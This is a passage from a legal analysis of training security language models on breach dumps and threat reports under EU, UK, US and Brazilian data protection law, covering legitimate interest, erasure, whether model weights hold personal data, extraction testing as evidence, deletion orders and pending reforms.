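| Address of a victim company's mail server | Nobody, in most cases | Usually not |
| Internal address of an employee's computer | The employer | Yes for the employer, and for others only if they can identify the employee |
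| Plain hash of an email address | Anyone with a large list of addresses | Yes for almost any security company |
| HMAC pseudonym of an email address | Whoever holds the key | Yes for the key holder, perhaps not for others |

Whether a string is personal data can change when someone passes it on. The Court held that data is personal for the purposes of a transfer if the next recipient could reasonably identify the people in it. Before releasing a model trained on a pseudonymized corpus, a developer who cannot identify anyone in the corpus should therefore check whether its customers could. *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025), a post on the law firm blog Data Protection Report, considers a company that receives pseudonymized data to train a model and concludes that the bar for treating the data as non-personal remains high.

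*Between nuance and caution*, an academic analysis of the judgment, warns against definitions that play down the harm of singling someone out. This matters for indicators of compromise because a block list can cut off a household's internet access without anyone learning the householder's name.

### A legal basis for training

Few breach victims will have consented to training on their data, so a developer will usually rely on legitimate interest. For this basis to apply, the developer must have a lawful and specific interest, the processing must be necessary for it, and the interests of the people concerned must not outweigh it.

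Security work can meet the first condition more easily because Recital 49 of the GDPR, part of the explanatory text that guides its interpretation, recognises network security as a legitimate interest. The recital mentions both incident response teams and companies that sell security products. The EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive, NIS2, adds that security work may require processing IP addresses, web addresses and email addresses.

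Recital 49 covers only processing that is "strictly necessary and proportionate" for security. A company that blocks an address to protect its network is using the address for security, but one that trains a chatbot on the same address and sells access also has a commercial purpose, and any particular network benefits only indirectly.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, does not rule out a commercial purpose. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) lists threat detection and the development of a chatbot as possible legitimate interests. The other two conditions are harder for a product to meet.

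Processing is necessary only if there is no less intrusive way to achieve the purpose. DarkBERT sorted dark-web pages equally well with masked and unmasked addresses, so a developer building a similar classifier would struggle to justify leaving them unmasked. For a model that has to recall indicators, retrieval would often be the less intrusive choice because it keeps personal data out of the weights, and it gave better answers in Cheng and colleagues' tests.

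In the balancing step, the EDPB tells regulators to consider what people could reasonably expect, their relationship with the company, and whether they know that their data is online. Someone whose passwords an infostealer has copied typically has no connection with the company training on them and may not know about the theft. In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne allowed Meta to train on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users. Unlike breach victims, those users had published the data themselves and could object beforehand.

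Extra safeguards can change the outcome of the balancing step in the developer's favor. The EDPB suggests replacing names and email addresses with invented ones, leaving time between collection and training so that people can object, and filtering the model's output. Measures the law already requires, such as removing data the developer doesn't need, don't count in that step.

A company that handles a client's incident usually acts as a processor, which means it may use the client's data only on the client's instructions. If it trains its own model on the client's logs without permission, it becomes responsible for that use and needs its own legal basis. A response team that wants to train on its own old case files must also check whether training is compatible with the purpose it collected them for.

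### Sensitive data and named suspects

The GDPR prohibits processing special categories of data unless one of a short list of exceptions applies, so legitimate interest alone is not enough. These categories include information about health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. The browsing history in an infostealer log can by itself reveal several of them, and the files stolen from a hospital consist largely of health data.

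The EDPB cites a 2023 Court of Justice ruling on data collected in bulk. When the collector can't separate out the sensitive items during collection, the ban on processing sensitive data covers the whole set if even one item is sensitive and no exception applies to it. The exception for data that the person has clearly made public does not cover data that a thief published. A developer who downloads a complete leak and plans to scrub it later may therefore break the law before training begins.

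Under Article 10 of the GDPR, private companies may process personal data about criminal offences only under official control or if national or EU law authorises them. Threat reports that name a suspected hacker are an obvious example of such data. In 2019 the Court of Justice held that information about an investigation or trial counts as offence data even if nobody ever proves the offence. It is less clear whether Article 10 covers a security company's own suspicion before any official investigation.

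The publisher of a report may have a national exemption for journalism or research, but a company that later trains a commercial model on the report would need its own justification. A model can also attach an accusation to the wrong person. In March 2025 a Norwegian man complained to his country's regulator that ChatGPT had described him as the murderer of two of his children and had mixed the false story with true details of his life. For most uses of a security model, removing suspects' names before training would do little harm. An analyst who needs a name can find it in the report, along with the report's date and any correction.

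### Telling people and deleting their data

A company that gets personal data from someone other than the person concerned must normally tell that person within a month. It must explain who it is, why it wants the data and where the data came from. The company is exempt if this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, but it must then take other steps, such as publishing a notice.

The EDPB wants the exception to the duty to inform people individually applied strictly. In its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (July 2026), it accepts that some developers who scrape the web will qualify. Developers who train on infostealer logs have a weaker argument than most for using the exception, because the logs often contain victims' email addresses. Sending millions of messages is still a burden, but each message would also warn someone that criminals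 have their passwords.

Pseudonymizing personal data before sharing it does not remove the duty to inform the people it describes. In *EDPS v SRB*, the Court held that the Single Resolution Board should have told shareholders, when it collected their comments, that Deloitte might receive them, whether or not Deloitte could identify the shareholders. By the same reasoning, a response team that collects incident reports from employees should tell them at the time if a model developer will receive the reports, even in pseudonymized form.

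People can demand erasure if a company has processed their data unlawfully, or if they object and the company has no overriding grounds to continue. An attacker has these rights too, although a security company will often have strong grounds for keeping an indicator that is still in use. Regulators can also order erasure when no one has requested it.

After a developer deletes a row from the training set, a model already trained on it may still have memorized it. The EDPB suggests letting people report that a model has repeated their data, with the steps to reproduce it, so that the developer can try unlearning. Few victims could do this, because they would have to find a prompt that works, which might mean already having much of the text that contains the password. Retraining without the data is more reliable, but Borkar and colleagues found that removing some people's email addresses made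 a model reveal those of others. A developer should therefore test whether the retrained model reveals anyone's data, not just the data it deleted.

If other companies have copies of the model, the developer may also have to tell them about the erasure. The GDPR requires this for recipients of the data unless it is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

### Is the model itself personal data?

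In July 2024 the Hamburg data protection authority argued in a discussion paper that a language model contains no personal data. It reasoned that training breaks text into tokens and stores only statistical relationships between them, and that neither a fragment of a name nor the model's weights are information about a person. It added that a match between a model's output and its training data may be coincidence, and that extraction attacks may take more effort than is reasonable under the law.

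Five months later the EDPB took a different view. It said that information from training can remain "absorbed" in the weights, and that a model is anonymous only if the risks of someone extracting personal data from the weights and of queries producing it, deliberately or by accident, are both insignificant. An assessment of these risks must consider all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use, including their cost and the time they take. National regulators must take the utmost account of the opinion.

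| Issue | Hamburg, July 2024 | EDPB, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Does a language model contain personal data? | No | It depends on the model |
| Can people demand erasure from the weights? | No, their rights cover only inputs and outputs | Potentially, if the model is not anonymous |
| Does unlawful training affect later use? | No | It may, unless the developer shows that the model is anonymous |

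The extraction studies support the EDPB's case-by-case approach. Hamburg's point about coincidence holds for many names and post codes, which the Munich group's models often completed without having seen the letters. But coincidence doesn't explain the social security numbers that Carlini and colleagues extracted from a network trained on Enron emails, or the email addresses that Borkar and colleagues found by removing data and retraining. Someone can also extract a number that a model doesn't store in one piece.

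The EDPB says in its opinion that a model designed to provide personal data from its training set can't be anonymous. That includes a model trained to recall attackers' email addresses or the people behind an alias. The model's developer could reasonably argue that file hashes and company servers are different, because they are not personal data.

Whether a model counts as anonymous can also depend on who has it. The EDPB allows regulators to expect less testing of a model that only employees can use than of one that anyone can download. According to *It's all 'relative'* (Chatzitheodorou, 2026), the EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation likewise treat the same data as anonymous for one organisation and personal for another. A model could therefore be anonymous for the public but not for members of a sharing group who hold redacted copies of the reports, since they can use those copies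 as prompts to try to recover what was removed.

France's regulator, the CNIL, issued practical advice based on the opinion in July 2025. It told developers to analyse whether their models are anonymous, normally by attacking them, and to document the results. It also accepted that a system built on a non-anonymous model can fall outside the GDPR if filters and access limits prevent extraction. This helps a company that hosts its own model, but not one that gives its clients an adapter.

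### Extraction tests as evidence

A developer who claims that a model is anonymous has to prove it. The EDPB considers that a regulator who is not convinced by the developer's records may find a breach of the duty to demonstrate compliance. The records should show who tested the model, when and how, and the results. They should also cover the training set, including the address of each web source and the steps taken to remove personal data.

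The likelihood of extraction must be insignificant "for any data subject", so a low average leakage rate is not enough. Kapelinski and Kreutz planted 20 canaries. If a test recovers none of 20, the true extraction rate could still be as high as about 14% (at 95% confidence). Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 canaries with no extractions. Even then, up to 1,000 people could be exposed in a dump covering a million.

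Canaries also need to resemble the most exposed records, such as a password that recurs in many files. Failing to extract canaries that appear only once would be weak evidence that the model has not memorized such a password. The tests should also include membership inference, measured at very low false-alarm rates, because the mere fact that someone appears in a collection of infostealer logs is sensitive.

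The legal reasonable-means standard roughly matches the distinction Cooper and colleagues draw between extractable and memorized text. But the law also takes account of technological developments, and a better search method could make more of the memorized text extractable, so a developer should repeat its extraction tests. The EDPB notes that passing a test shows resistance only to the attacks it covered.

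Differential privacy can strengthen the case because its guarantee also covers attacks not yet invented. The records should state the privacy unit and how often strings repeat across units, since repetition weakens the guarantee. They should also include the model's results before fine-tuning, without which a regulator or developer might confuse real leaks with lucky guesses.

If a developer releases a model after tests show that it leaks personal data, a regulator could use the results against the developer. Skipping the tests is no safer under the GDPR, because the developer must be able to prove that it complies.

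### Buying a model that someone trained unlawfully

A bank that buys a security model is responsible for its own use of any personal data in it. The EDPB expects such a buyer to check where the training data came from, and specifically whether the source was a data breach. Some uses of leaked data have a legal basis, so a breach origin doesn't prove that the training was unlawful, but it should prompt more questions. The published documentation for models such as Foundation-Sec-8B and PRIMUS describes scrubbing in too little detail to answer them.

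If the developer trained the model unlawfully and it still holds personal data, a regulator would consider the unlawful training when judging whether a buyer of the model has a legitimate interest. If the model is demonstrably anonymous, the unlawful training should not affect later use. The developer can still face penalties for the training itself.

### Fines and orders to delete models

The maximum fine for breaking the GDPR's core principles is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. People who suffer harm can also claim compensation. A regulator can order a company to delete part of a training set or, if that is not possible, the whole set or the model, provided the order is proportionate. The EDPB suggests that regulators consider whether retraining would fix the problem. Italian law also forbids any use of data that a company processed in breach of data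 protection rules.

Whether a deletion order is proportionate may depend on how the company trained the model. Deleting a LoRA adapter that took a few hours to train loses little work and leaves the original model intact. A company that mixed breach data into pretraining could lose the whole model. Keeping sensitive sources in separate adapters therefore makes erasure easier and limits how much a company would lose under a deletion order.

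The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, has the longest record of such orders.

| Case | What the company did | What it had to delete |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | Deceived Facebook users to collect their data | The data and any algorithms derived from it |
| Everalbum, 2021 | Misled users about face recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts | Those photos, and the models it had developed with users' photos |
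| WW International, 2022 | Collected children's data through a weight-loss app without parents' consent | The data and any models built with it |
| Rite Aid, 2023 | Used face recognition that wrongly flagged shoppers as thieves | The images and any models derived from them |

None of these cases involved a language model or a breach dump. Most concerned companies that had deceived or mistreated their own customers, whereas a security company that trains on leaked data has usually made no promises to the victims. The FTC would probably have to argue that the training was unfair. To do so, it would need to show substantial harm that people could not reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. Passwords output by a public model would be good evidence of such harm.

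In a closer parallel, South Korea's regulator ordered the payment company Alipay in January 2025 to destroy a model that scored how likely customers were to run out of money. Alipay had built the model from the data of Kakao Pay users without a valid legal basis.

### Britain, California and Brazil

Britain kept the GDPR's main rules after leaving the EU but has made security work easier. Since February 2026, a company that needs to process data to detect or prevent crime can rely on a "recognised legitimate interest" and skip the balancing step. The processing must still be necessary, so the choice between raw and scrubbed data matters as much as in the EU. British law also explicitly counts allegations as offence data, a point Article 10 leaves open, and lets companies process such data to prevent or detect unlawful acts, under conditions.

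Since January 2025, California's privacy law has specified that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it, so an extraction test is directly relevant to whether a model contains such information. But the ordinary right to deletion covers only data that a business collected from the person, which excludes breach dumps. People have a stronger remedy against data brokers, companies that sell data about people with whom they have no direct relationship. Since August 2026, brokers have had to act on deletion requests submitted through a single state website. A company that sells infostealer data could qualify as a broker.

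Brazil's law resembles the GDPR and does not allow companies to process sensitive data on the basis of legitimate interest. In July 2024 the country's regulator stopped Meta from training on Brazilians' posts. It lifted the ban the following month after Meta agreed to inform users and make it easier to object. The law limits fines to 2% of a company's revenue in Brazil, up to 50 million reais per violation, which is far below the European maximum.

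### Changes under way in December 2026

The GDPR's rules on AI may change, but not soon. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments to EU digital law, which Inside Privacy's *European Commission proposes revisions to GDPR and other digital rules* calls the Digital Omnibus. The package would have narrowed the definition of personal data and stated that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop AI. In February 2026 the EU's data protection bodies opposed the new definition and saw no need for the AI clause, according to the conference slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*.

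The member states' governments, which negotiate in the Council, first rejected much of the Digital Omnibus package. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reports that a May draft deleted three of the Commission's four main changes to the GDPR. The Council settled its position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that this position keeps the existing definition of personal data and adds standards for pseudonymization. The position also restores a clause on AI training and would allow some use of sensitive data for training, with safeguards.

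The privacy group noyb calls the result a massive loophole (*AI: EU Member States approve "digital expropriation" of Europeans for AI companies*, 2026). Cornelißen (*Daten-Omnibus*, 2026) sees less of a change, since many developers already rely on legitimate interest and the clause would mainly remove doubt about whether they may. The clause would do little to help a security company meet the necessity and balancing conditions, if both still apply. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations with the Council can begin only after that. Ströbele Romero (*EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, 2026) found Parliament's political groups still far apart in October.

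The EDPB has also yet to finalise its guidance on scraping and anonymisation. Public comment on the drafts closed on 30 October. In the scraping draft, the EDPB advises developers to consider synthetic data first, to avoid websites that structurally contain certain kinds of data, and to date and check what they collect. Sites that publish stolen data would be strong candidates for exclusion. Dates are also useful for IP addresses, which pass from one customer to another, though a model may memorize an address without its date.

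The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a template that the Commission issued in July 2025. The summary must list the main datasets and the most heavily scraped web domains, but need not list individual records. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older ones have until August 2027 to comply. A separate part of the Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed other deadlines in the Act.

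The public summary of training data will contain little information about most security models. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that adapts someone else's model normally has to publish a summary only if its training uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Cisco trained Foundation-Sec-8B on about 25 gibibytes of security text, less than a thousandth of what Meta used for the underlying Llama model. A company could fine-tune a model on a breach dump without having to list the dump in a public summary.
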